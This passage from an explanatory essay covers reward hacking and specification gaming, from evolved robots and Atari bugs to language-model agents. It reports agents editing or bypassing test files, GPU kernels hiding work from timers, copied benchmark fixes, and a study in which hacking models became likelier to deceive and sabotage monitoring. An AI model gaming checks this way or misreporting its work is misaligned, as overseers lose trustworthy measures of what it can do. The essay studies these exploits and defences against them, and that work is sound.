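The deceleration of an aircraft is the braking force divided by its mass. If the simulator records the force as zero, the deceleration is zero for both a light fighter and a heavy bomber, and so is the stress on the pilot, hook and cable. Adding noise may not reveal the exploit either. If the program records any force above some limit as zero, and a controller commands a hundred times that limit, a 10 per cent error would still leave the command far above the limit. Lehman and colleagues write that the force came out as zero only "sometimes", so the real scores may have varied more than this.

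Two other checks could have exposed the overflow for any aircraft. One is to repeat the calculation in a number format that holds larger values. The other is to check that the simulation conserves momentum. An aircraft of mass m that lands at speed v and stops must lose momentum mv, so the average force multiplied by the braking time must equal mv. A simulation in which an aircraft stops with almost no force breaks that law.

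Fixing one flaw may only expose another. When William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists changed their energy model to prevent this, but the next results violated another physical law. Atari games also have loopholes. One let a network playing Q\*bert earn points by repeatedly luring enemies off the pyramid.

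### Language models that change or bypass the check

A language-model agent can often read and edit the files around its task, so it has more ways to affect its score than an evolved robot has. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures published in June 2025 by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR varied the instructions for a task and counted how often the model exploited the evaluator. The rate was 80 per cent with the original wording and did not change when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 70 per cent when METR asked the model not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

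These figures describe the model's behaviour on fresh attempts, not the scores that a finished program retained. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, also caution that METR's cases are examples from particular tasks, not estimates of how common the behaviour is. The cases do show that rewording a task can leave an exploit almost as frequent as before.

The same overview summarizes a training study that Anthropic published in November 2025. Models that learned to exploit their tests also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A safety test made up only of such chats could therefore have missed the problem, however much the chats varied.

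Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later audited the benchmarks themselves in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They built an agent called BenchJack that searches a benchmark's code for flaws and then constructs an exploit, using only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the tests ran in the same container as the submitted code, so the code could alter the reported results. Switching to a different or harder software bug would not lower such an exploit's score.

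This audit measured what the benchmarks allow, but other reports give some idea of what models usually do. IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but according to Wang, Li and colleagues, it got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the repair in the project's history. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution rather than worked one out. A copied repair can be correct and so pass any number of new tests, which means copying fails only when the model loses access to the answer.

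### GPU programs that hid their running time

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. Benchmarks score a kernel by its speed-up, which is a reference program's running time divided by the kernel's. Even a kernel that gives the right answer can exploit this score if the timer is wrong.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks. In the first version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels (32.8 per cent) ran part of their work in a separate queue on the processor. The benchmark timed only the main queue, so the clock stopped before the work was finished. The reported overall speed-up was 18-fold.

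New inputs cannot expose this exploit, because the kernel computes the right answer for each of them. Li and colleagues tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs, having found that the five used in earlier work were too few, but adding more inputs would not have corrected the timing. They also repeated any speed-up above threefold on a second GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10 per cent. This is a sensible way to remove random fluctuations, but if the second machine uses the same timing code, it will fail to count the same work.

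The repaired timer waits for every queue. The team now reports a mean speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a flaw in the same benchmark's correctness check. The evaluator ran the reference program first, and the tested kernel then received the same block of memory for its output. A kernel could compute part of the answer and leave the reference program's results in the rest of the memory, and the whole output would look correct. Testing with fresh inputs could not expose the flaw, because the reference program wrote the right answer for each new input into that memory just before the kernel ran. The researchers fixed the flaw by running the tested kernel first.

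Other timing exploits do behave as the rule predicts. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000-fold and notes that a kernel could store its first answer and return it in every later run. This exploit fails if the evaluator supplies new data for each timed run and checks the answers, because the stored answer is then wrong.

### Scores that stay flat on harder tasks

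A score that holds steady as the task gets harder can itself be a warning sign. Let w be the chance that an agent wins honestly at some level of difficulty, and h the share of attempts in which it uses an exploit. If the exploit always wins, then

success rate = h + (1 − h)w.

Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of easy games and 30 per cent of hard ones when it plays honestly. If it never cheats on the easy games but cheats on 86 per cent of the hard ones, and cheating always wins, its success rate is about 90 per cent on both. The constant success rate then hides a large drop in honest ability.

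Agents seem to cheat more as tasks get harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three puzzles with five levels of difficulty each. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more times. They also planted exploits, such as a hidden file with the solution, so that the software could record every use of one. For most models and puzzles, the exploit rate rose with difficulty. Each combination had only ten attempts, so the individual rates are rough, but the trend fits Helff and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 nano wrote more lists for harder train puzzles.

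The most extreme change to a test makes the task impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. This reverses the rule of thumb, because a program that follows the instructions fails the changed tests and only one that cheats can pass them.

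GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected result was wrong, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9 per cent. The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running the original fix and an empty one, and removed any test that either passed. They could not check the short problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

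Some of the cheating, such as recognizing particular test cases, would also have failed an ordinary test with new inputs. Other programs returned objects that counted as equal to any expected answer, so they would still have passed. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, changing the test files accounted for more than 79 per cent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. Extra tests in the same editable files might not have caught that.

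A correct solution can also keep the same score when the test changes. A correct sorting program gets full marks on lists of any length, just as a correct rule about trains still holds when the names change. In such cases, the amount of work done is more useful to check than the score. A sorting program has to read every number, so it should take longer over ten million numbers than over ten, while a program that returns an empty list can take the same time for both. The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten. If an agent gets full marks on both puzzles in a handful of steps, it has not moved the disks by the rules.

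The same check works for GPU kernels. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the standard method takes about 2n³ operations, so doubling n means eight times as much work. If the measured time hardly changes, the timer may be missing some of that work. However, the check needs large inputs. *Kevin* notes that many KernelBench inputs were so small that the fixed time needed to start the kernel made up much of the running time. With such small inputs, the measured time could stay nearly the same even for a kernel without an exploit.

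Physical limits give a firmer test. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, calculates a minimum running time for each task:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

A kernel that appears to beat this limit triggers an audit, but the audit may find that the kernel is legitimate. The limit is calculated only from the sizes of the matrices, and their contents may allow a shortcut. In one task that Li and colleagues describe, the reference program turned a list of N numbers into a full matrix, with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, and then did a complete matrix multiplication. The trained model's version multiplied each row of the other matrix by one number. It needed about one Nth of the operations and ran 64 times faster, and the gain was real. A limit based on the full multiplication could still have flagged it.

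This kind of suspicion helped uncover the overflow in the aircraft simulator. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect brakes appeared almost immediately.

### Changing the scoring step as well

Defenders of the rule can reply that scoring is part of the test, so a proper trial should change g too. If e stands for the version of the scoring step, the formula becomes

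score(x, d, e) = gₑ(outcome(x, d)).

Many of these exploits fail under the right change of e. Returning an empty list fails if the test also checks that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Deleting the answers no longer helps if the scorer keeps its own copy, and the hidden GPU work is counted if the timer covers every queue. On this view, the exploits survived because the engineers changed too little.

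The reply is correct, but it makes the rule much harder to apply, because a useful change to g requires some idea of what the first version missed, while rerunning a program with a new seed takes no insight. Writing the scoring code a second time can catch programming errors but not a wrong goal. Two engineers who independently wrote code to measure average speed would both reward Sims's falling towers.

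A changed scorer can also be wrong. In EvilGenie, faulty tests failed legitimate programs, and an engineer who adds more tests may add more faults. *TestJack* (2026) tries to limit this risk by using two agents. The first examines a program that has passed a benchmark and writes new tests to expose its faults. The second then compares those tests with the original instructions and decides which to keep.

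Scoring a candidate that does nothing is an easy change that applies to many tests. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes how the company prepared tasks for training an agent to use a computer's command line. A script that did nothing had to score zero five times in a row, and a reference solution had to get full marks five times in a row. A do-nothing check would have caught the empty list. It would also have caught the falling towers if someone had tried a tall body with no working muscles. It would probably have missed the aircraft overflow, because a brake that does nothing lets the aircraft roll on.

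### Separate scoring environments

Many developers now also keep the scoring code out of the candidate's reach. Reflection applies each submitted software repair in a fresh environment, so the agent's other changes to its workspace don't carry over. It also removes later project history that could reveal the answer. For its command-line tasks, Reflection first let the agent and the scorer share one environment, but separated them after finding that this was generally not robust to reward hacking.

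The GPU benchmarks have made similar changes. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer and accuracy checks in processes that the kernel cannot reach, and *CANN Bench* (2026) rejects a run if the timing functions can no longer be trusted. *SOL-ExecBench* gives each timed run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses and bans the use of several queues. The ban closes a loophole but also rules out a legitimate way to speed up some programs, which the researchers consider acceptable for most of their tasks.

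When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them preserved honest performance and stopped the most direct form of tampering, but the models could still write programs that recognized particular tests.

Separation is incomplete if the scorer still has to run the submitted code, because that code can interfere with whatever runs alongside it. A candidate may also behave differently in the two environments. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Ofria tested each mutant in an isolated environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognized the test's fixed inputs and stopped replicating there.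 Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but organisms evolved that sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed by luck. Ofria solved this by tracking replication rates in the main environment.

Developers can also search for weaknesses before a candidate does. Wang, Li and colleagues chose four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, then repeatedly ran BenchJack on them and patched what it found. The share of tasks BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100 per cent to less than 10 per cent, and two of the benchmarks had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds. These figures count only the exploits that BenchJack could find.

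### Judges that read the code

The other common defence is to have a language model judge read the submitted program. Reflection does this for every software repair that passes its tests, and gives zero reward to any that the judge classifies as a successful hack. A judge can detect a program that always returns an empty list without anyone having to guess which inputs would expose it.

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built a judge into an evolutionary search. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. Without a judge, one of their models produced programs with scores above 10¹⁰. No valid packing can score above √(26/π), or about 2.88, because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1 and, for a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when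 they are all equal.

The judge rejected about 8 per cent of the programs by GPT-5.2-Codex in one set-up and 17 per cent in another, but none by the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The researchers conclude that judging helps the search when a model is capable enough to cheat, but their best scores don't show a gain. After they discarded every score above 3, GPT-5.2-Codex reached 2.63599 without the judge in both set-ups. With the judge, it reached the same score in one and 2.63110 in the other. The simple cutoff worked at least as well as the judge here, though many tasks have no known limit on which to base one.

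Judges also miss much of the cheating in larger programs. Zhong and colleagues found that language models detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger tasks based on SWE-bench.

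## What happens when the optimizer is trained on the perturbations

An engineer who finds that a change of conditions exposes exploits will often want to build that change into the search. Each candidate then has to score well in noise or from several starting states, so the search should stop producing the exploits that failed. This often works, but it also makes passing the changed test weaker evidence that a candidate's method is sturdy. A candidate from a search without noise will probably pass a noisy test only if its method is sturdy, but one from a search with noise was selected for scoring well in that noise and may do so for another reason.

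The engineer learns less from a pass when the optimizer has been trained on the perturbations. We can see how much less by splitting the error e in the earlier model of a winner's score, q + e, into two parts. In version i of the simulator, the score becomes q + a + bᵢ, where q is still how well the candidate does the task, a is error that every version shares, such as error from a faulty collision routine, and bᵢ is error that occurs only in version i. Suppose again that all the terms are independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and that the search keeps the candidate with the highest average score. The table shows where the winner's lead over the typical candidate comes from, on average.

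| Versions used in the search | Doing the task well | Error shared by all versions | Error specific to the versions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 48% | 48% | 5% |

When the engineer tries the winner in a new version, it loses only the part of its lead shown in the last column. A winner found by searching one version loses a third of its lead, which is half of the part due to error. A winner found by searching ten versions loses only about 5 per cent, although error still accounts for more than half of its lead. The ten-version search did produce a better winner, but the small loss makes that winner look far more trustworthy than it is.

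Helff and colleagues rewarded a model only for answers that still passed after renaming. A shortcut that uses no names would also have earned that reward, so the same caution applies to this model.

### Robots evolved with too little noise and too much

A controller can come to depend on the noise in its training, as Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They worked with the Khepera, the small wheeled robot that Jakobi later used for the T-junction task. They measured how the real robot's sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and evolved neural networks to control a simulated version. One task was to cover as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders, and the other was to drive to a desk lamp.

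The researchers compared three levels of noise: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that. They ran the search five times for each task and noise level, which gave 30 controllers. Then they loaded each controller onto the real robot and gave it two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The table gives the averages.

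| Noise in the simulation | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The match averaged 7.9 across both tasks with realistic noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with twice the realistic amount. These gaps are about two and a half to three times their standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. But the researchers scored the match themselves, by eye, and tested only one kind of robot.

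One controller from the noiseless simulation always turned exactly ninety degrees. This kept the simulated robot circling the room indefinitely, with a good score. The controller was blind on one side, which didn't matter as long as the robot stayed on that path. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it left the path and hit things, which is the collapse the rule of thumb predicts.

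A controller evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the other side of the robot. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received so little light that they never drove both wheels forward together without noise. In the simulation, the extra noise sometimes raised both signals at once, and the robot moved towards the lamp. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and occasionally backed into the rear wall. The controller scored 7 for quality and 2 for its match with reality, the lowest match score of all 30.

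An engineer who tested this controller at the noise level used in training would have approved it. The engineer would have had to reduce the noise to expose the problem, but engineers usually increase it when testing robustness.

### Organisms that adapted to a screening test

A search can also adapt to a test that removes candidates without awarding points. Charles Ofria used a test that deleted digital organisms if they replicated faster than their parents. Some organisms first defeated it by recognizing its fixed inputs. Once the inputs were random, organisms evolved that sometimes passed by luck.

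Lehman and colleagues explain that performing certain tasks let an organism run its code more quickly and so replicate faster. An organism that performed such a task only half the time had an even chance of passing the test by luck.

A rough calculation shows why this was worth the risk. Suppose the task doubles an organism's replication rate, and the organism and its descendants perform it half the time, with no further mutations. The test halves the organism's chance of survival once. After that, its line grows 1.5 times as much per generation as a line that never performs the task. The first line's expected size is 0.5 × 1.5² ≈ 1.1 times the second's after two generations and about 29 times after ten.

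Repeating the test would have helped only partly. An organism that performed the task half the time would pass ten tests in a row about once in a thousand attempts, but one that performed it 5 per cent of the time would pass all ten in 60 per cent of attempts. More tests would have favoured organisms that rarely performed the task and so gained less speed from it.

Ofria's eventual solution, tracking each line of descent in the main environment, worked because the system then measured the organisms where they actually replicated.

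### Finding a route first and practising it under noise

Training on perturbations can also make a fragile result robust. *First return, then explore* does this for Atari games with Go-Explore, a method that first searches a predictable version of a game for high-scoring sequences of moves. Go-Explore then trains a neural network to reach similar scores in an unpredictable version.

Its best-known test is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, then jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random moves earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

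Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with the best sequence of moves to each. It reloads a saved situation, makes up to 100 random moves from there, and stores anything new. If a route has ten obstacles, each with a one-in-ten chance of being passed, a player that saves after each obstacle needs about a hundred attempts, while one that always starts from the beginning needs about ten billion.

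The resulting sequences are as brittle as those of the Brute, an Atari program that only memorizes moves. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) write in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that the sequences fail in even slightly different situations, such as when the game starts after a few idle moves.

To make a robust player, Go-Explore trains a network with Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm. The algorithm starts the network just before the end of a successful sequence and trains it until it often does at least as well as the sequence from that point. It then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats until the network can play from the beginning. The network takes the screen as input, so it can learn to react when the game departs from the sequence.

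Watching the screen isn't enough to make a network robust to perturbations, though. Salimans and Chen trained a network on one human demonstration without sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous move. It scored 74,500, slightly more than the demonstration. With sticky actions switched on, the trained network averaged 10,000, a retained score R of 0.13. When a random action replaced its choice one time in a hundred, it averaged 8,400. Up to 30 idle moves at the start did little harm. Salimans and Chen also report anecdotally that human players lose many points to random disturbances, though fewer than the network.

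The Go-Explore researchers therefore trained with both sticky actions and idle moves. For six of the eleven games they trained on, the table compares the average score of the best sequences from the predictable game with the trained players' average score under both disturbances.

| Game | Sequence in the predictable game | Trained player under noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | 2.32 |
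| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 1.77 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 1.00 |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 | 0.97 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 0.74 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 0.57 |

In the other five games, the score stayed the same or rose. Some of the gains arose because each player learned from the sequences of ten separate searches and could follow the best of them. During training, the players also found points that the sequences had missed.

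Another version of Go-Explore stored details such as the character's room and position. Its trained players averaged 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 on Pitfall, where the maximum is about 112,000. A variant that used similar details, but learned under sticky actions from the start and never reloaded a saved game, averaged 97,728 and 20,093 on the two games. The comparison is rough because the variant trained on about half as many frames and differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that an engineer who rejected the sequences for being fragile would have lost a valuable starting point for training the best players.

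### Bugs and loopholes after the training

The Go-Explore researchers report no point-scoring bug in the players they trained this way. But they didn't train a player on Q\*bert, the game with the blinking bug worth nearly a million points. Their search of the predictable version of Q\*bert averaged 999,975 points over five runs, while the best learned player in their comparison scored 26,172. Q\*bert scores come in steps of 25, so every run must have reached the highest score below a million.

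That gap makes the blinking bug a plausible explanation, but the researchers don't say how the sequences scored. The search also came within a hundred points of a million in Frostbite and Road Runner, so a score that close to a million doesn't prove that it found a bug. Training a network on these sequences under sticky actions would test whether it can learn to trigger the bug reliably.

In Montezuma's Revenge, one loophole persisted despite training under noise. The variant trained with sticky actions from the start began to lose lives on purpose. Losing a life doesn't reduce the score, and it can carry the player past a hazard or back to the entrance of a room. The noise didn't discourage this, presumably because dying takes little precision. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on whether the task is to score points or to survive.

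The researchers had to deal with the habit because of a separate fault in the emulator, which stops a player on its last life from reaching the next level. They ended each game at the first death, so sacrificing a life no longer gained anything. As with many of the robust exploits, the remedy was to change the rules of the test rather than add noise.

### Recovery as a criterion

Go-Explore's success suggests another way to judge a fragile result, which is to ask whether a new search under the perturbation can reach the same score. Call this the recovered score:

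Q(d) = (score at d of the best candidate from a new search at d) / (original candidate's score at d = 0).

The retained score R is measured on one frozen candidate. Q measures what the optimizer can achieve after it has had a chance to adapt, and the ratios in the Go-Explore table are values of Q.

For a memorized sequence, Q depends heavily on the optimizer. The Brute recovered 4 per cent of its Asterix score when it retrained under sticky actions, so its Q is 0.04. If the learning program DQN had done the retraining instead, Q would have been about 0.45.

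A low Q can be misleading, as it was for Pitfall. In 2018, Lehman, Clune and Stanley had sequences that scored more than 60,000 points but could reliably train players to collect only about 21,000. They suspected that some rooms look identical but require different moves. The later players averaged 102,571, so the earlier shortfall came from the training method, not a flaw in the sequences the search had found. The low ratio for Gravitar may have a similar cause, since Salimans and Chen had trouble training on that game and thought its images might be harder to interpret.

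Fragile discoveries give mixed results. Thompson's tone discriminator does well by this criterion, because a new search across several chips and temperatures produced a sturdier circuit, though with the help of a clock. An unstable singularity in a fluid equation cannot be recovered, because random disturbances divert the flow from it whatever starting state the new search chooses. If the equation also has a stable singularity, the new search might find that one instead and receive a full score for producing a blow-up, without recovering the original discovery.

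*First return, then explore* gives a more everyday example of the same problem. A robot has to cross a busy highway that has an overpass some distance away. If the search can save and reload the simulation, it will probably find a lucky series of moves that takes the robot straight through the traffic. The crossing breaks no rule of the simulation, but the robot may have no reliable way to repeat it when the cars move differently. A new search with random traffic should find the overpass. So an engineer who uses this criterion has to compare the methods as well as the scores.

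A robust exploit passes immediately. For example, if a sorting test accepts an empty list, a new search with different inputs can return an empty list again, and Q is 1. The new search can also make a fragile exploit more reliable. For instance, it can train a network to time the blinking bug in Q\*bert from many starting states.

A high Q therefore means there is a dependable way to earn the score, which helps an engineer decide whether a fragile result deserves more work. Someone still has to check whether that method accomplishes the intended task.

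### Keeping some perturbations out of the search

These cases are a reason to hold some perturbations back until the search has finished. The search did not select for passing them, so a pass is still informative. Jakobi's narrowest real corridor had this advantage because its width was outside the range used in evolution.

The reserved perturbation has to differ in kind from those used in training. After training with sticky actions, a new random seed only produces another sample of the same noise. In the model at the start of this section, the new seed changes b but not the shared error a. A different physics engine, or a timer written by someone else, has a better chance of changing a. The lamp-seeking Khepera is a reason to include a test with less noise than the search used.

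The main objection is that holding a perturbation back from training makes the final product worse. A robot that will work on wet floors should be trained on wet floors. An engineer can partly avoid this problem by reserving changes that the robot will never encounter in use, such as a different method of calculating motion. But Jakobi's technique works by randomizing these artificial features during the search, so reserving all of them would give up its benefit. A reasonable compromise is to randomize most of them and reserve a few for the final test.

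A reserved test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the engineer runs a new search after every failure, the engineer is selecting for results that pass the test, even though the optimizer never sees it. Suppose every search produces an exploit that has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes within ten searches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

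The Go-Explore researchers guarded against a version of this problem. They saved copies of each player during training, tested the most promising ones on 100 games each, and picked the best. Because that copy might have scored well by luck, they played another 1,000 games with it and published the new average, which removed the bias from picking the best copy. But the new games had the same kinds of noise as training, so a loophole that worked under all that noise would have raised the new average too.

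## How much a collapse should change one's mind

A collapse in a test that the optimizer never saw is still only evidence. How much it should count depends partly on how often exploits and genuine solutions collapse in that test, and partly on how likely an exploit was beforehand:

odds of an exploit after a collapse = odds before × P(collapse | exploit) / P(collapse | genuine).

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. P(collapse | exploit) is the share of exploits that collapse, and P(collapse | genuine) is the share of genuine solutions that do. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the result passes the changed test, the same formula applies, using the shares that pass.

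In an example with invented numbers, 5 per cent of 1,000 candidates are exploits. The test makes 80 per cent of the exploits collapse, but only 10 per cent of the genuine solutions. So 40 exploits and 95 genuine solutions collapse, and exploits make up only 30 per cent of the 135 collapses. An exploit is 8 times as likely to collapse as a genuine solution (a likelihood ratio of 8), but genuine solutions outnumber exploits by 19 to 1 at the start. Of the 865 candidates that pass, 10 are exploits, or 1.2 per cent.

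If half the candidates are exploits, the same test leads to very different conclusions. Of the 450 candidates that collapse, 400 (89 per cent) are exploits. A pass is also less reassuring, because of the 550 candidates that pass, 100 (18 per cent) are exploits.

In the first case, an engineer who rejects every candidate that collapses loses 95 genuine solutions to get rid of 40 exploits. This is worthwhile only if approving an exploit is at least 2.4 times as harmful as losing a genuine solution. That is surely true for an aircraft brake, but it may not be for a mathematical result, and it often makes more sense to examine the 135 candidates than to reject them all.

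A second collapse usually adds less evidence than the first. Suppose a candidate fails with one random seed and then with another. The first failure multiplies the odds of an exploit by 8, which raises the chance from 5 to 30 per cent. Multiplying by 8 again would raise it to 77 per cent, but that is right only if the two failures are independent among exploits and also among genuine solutions. If every candidate that fails with one seed fails with them all, the second failure adds nothing and the chance stays at 30 per cent.

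### When genuine solutions are fragile or exploits are robust

The two collapse rates differ from field to field. In the table, the share of exploits among candidates stays at 5 per cent, and all the rates are again invented.

| Situation | Exploits that collapse | Genuine solutions that collapse | Chance of an exploit after a collapse | Chance of an exploit after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
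| Genuine solutions are fragile | 80% | 60% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Exploits are robust | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Both | 20% | 60% | 2% | 10% |
| Genuine solutions provably survive | 80% | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |

Some of the Atari players belong in the second row, since many used no known bug but still lost from a new starting position. Flaws in the scoring code belong in the third row because changing the inputs seldom affects them. When both problems occur together, as in the fourth row, a collapse is evidence against an exploit.

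The last row corresponds to tests such as renaming the objects in a logic puzzle. Helff and colleagues derived from logic that a real rule must pass such a test, so a single failure is conclusive, however rare exploits are. But a pass is only slightly more reassuring than in the first row, because a fifth of exploits still pass.

### Rates from real tests

Few researchers have published all the numbers the formula needs, but Gabor and colleagues come close. On problems whose tests were sound, 270 programs passed all the visible tests without tampering with the test files. Eight of them contained copied answers or heuristics that did not solve the general problem. Five of those eight failed a hidden test, compared with 4 of the other 262, so the likelihood ratio is about 41. A program that failed still had only a 56 per cent chance of being one of the eight, because those eight made up just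 3 per cent of the 270.

The answer also depends on what counts as an exploit. If the heuristics count as honest attempts, the likelihood ratio hardly changes, but the chance that a failing program is an exploit drops to 2 in 9. All these figures come from a handful of cases and could easily be far off. They also count any failure on the hidden tests, however small, and a collapse is a much larger failure. Each of the four honest programs failed only one hidden test.

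The starting odds can vary widely within one benchmark. The three coding agents wrote copied answers into 4 of their 435 programs (about 1 per cent) for the problems with sound tests, but into 9 of 27 for the nine problems whose tests rejected correct answers or broke the stated rules. An engineer who knows that a test is faulty should therefore start out much more suspicious.

The US standards agency NIST also found different rates of what it calls grader gaming. The rate was 0.2 per cent on one benchmark, where models commented out checks to pass unit tests. It was 4.8 per cent on NIST's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models have to exploit a known security flaw in a server but some crashed the server instead. With the invented likelihood ratio of 8, a collapse would mean a 1.6 per cent chance of an exploit at the first rate and 29 per cent at the second.

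A candidate that won a search over thousands of others is more likely than a typical candidate to be an exploit, so neither figure would be the right starting point for it.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces the Evaluator Stress Test, which detects exploits automatically by perturbing the evaluator. In reinforcement learning, its precision (the share of flagged cases that are exploits) is 78.4 per cent, and its recall (the share of all exploits that it flags) is 81.7 per cent. For language models, the figures are 74.2 and 78.6 per cent. These look like the measurements that the rule of thumb has lacked.

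The reinforcement learning figures have a different origin, however. They already appear in the July 2025 version of the work, Shihab, Akter and Sharma's *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), which contains no perturbation test. There they describe six detectors that watch an agent while it trains:

- One compares the reward used in training with a separate measure of the true objective, such as whether the agent completed the game.
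- Another checks whether those two quantities stop rising and falling together.
- A third looks for unusual patterns in the rewards, such as sudden jumps.
- A fourth looks for unusual sequences of actions.
- A fifth flags scores far outside the normal range.
- The last watches for unauthorized access to the code that calculates the reward.

None of the combined detector's components scores a finished agent again under changed conditions. The first two can be used only by someone who knows the true objective, and an engineer with a suspicious score usually doesn't. Removing either of those two hurt the detector more than removing any other component.

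The later version reports the same precision, recall and results for each category of exploit as the earlier one. If the perturbation test replaced the six detectors, this exact match would be very hard to explain. If the test was added to them, it made no measurable difference. Either way, the reinforcement learning figures are not evidence that exploits collapse and genuine solutions survive.

A detector's precision depends on how common exploits are, so it doesn't carry over from one setting to another. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes of play and judged 21.3 per cent of them, or about 459, to be exploits. If the published figures apply to that whole set, the detectors caught about 375 of those and raised about 103 false alarms among the other 1,697 episodes, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 13. In a setting where only 5 per cent of episodes are exploits, the same detectors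 would have a precision of about 41 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the original set. The share of exploits in that set may also have been unusually high, since three of the 15 test environments were built to provoke them.

The language model figures have no counterpart in the July 2025 version, so they are more likely to measure the stress test itself. Their strength as evidence also depends on how common exploits were among the test cases. A precision of 74.2 per cent implies a likelihood ratio of 2.9 if half the test cases were exploits, but 11.5 if a fifth were.

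### Deciding what a solution should survive

The formula requires each candidate to be either an exploit or genuine. But people sometimes agree on everything a candidate does and still disagree about which it is, because they disagree about which changes a solution should survive.

In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, to follow winding trails of food on a grid. An organism could sense the cell it was on, including any cue to turn left or right, but not the next cell, so its only direct way to find the end of a trail was to step off it. Its bonus doubled with every new trail cell, and each step off the trail cancelled one doubling. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many and get half the maximum bonus.

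In one of the 50 populations, an organism got the maximum score on trails with right turns. It had evolved to count its steps and turn back along the trail after 127 of them. The number came from the position of one instruction in its program. The strategy first worked when a mutation inserted another instruction earlier in the program, pushing this one to position 128.

This worked because evolution had used only two right-turn trails, 132 and 133 cells long, both with 127 steps left after the third turn. When the researchers lengthened one of them, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar trail with left turns, it took the first turn in the wrong direction and never copied itself. Grabowski and colleagues call the strategy "brittle in unfamiliar environments".

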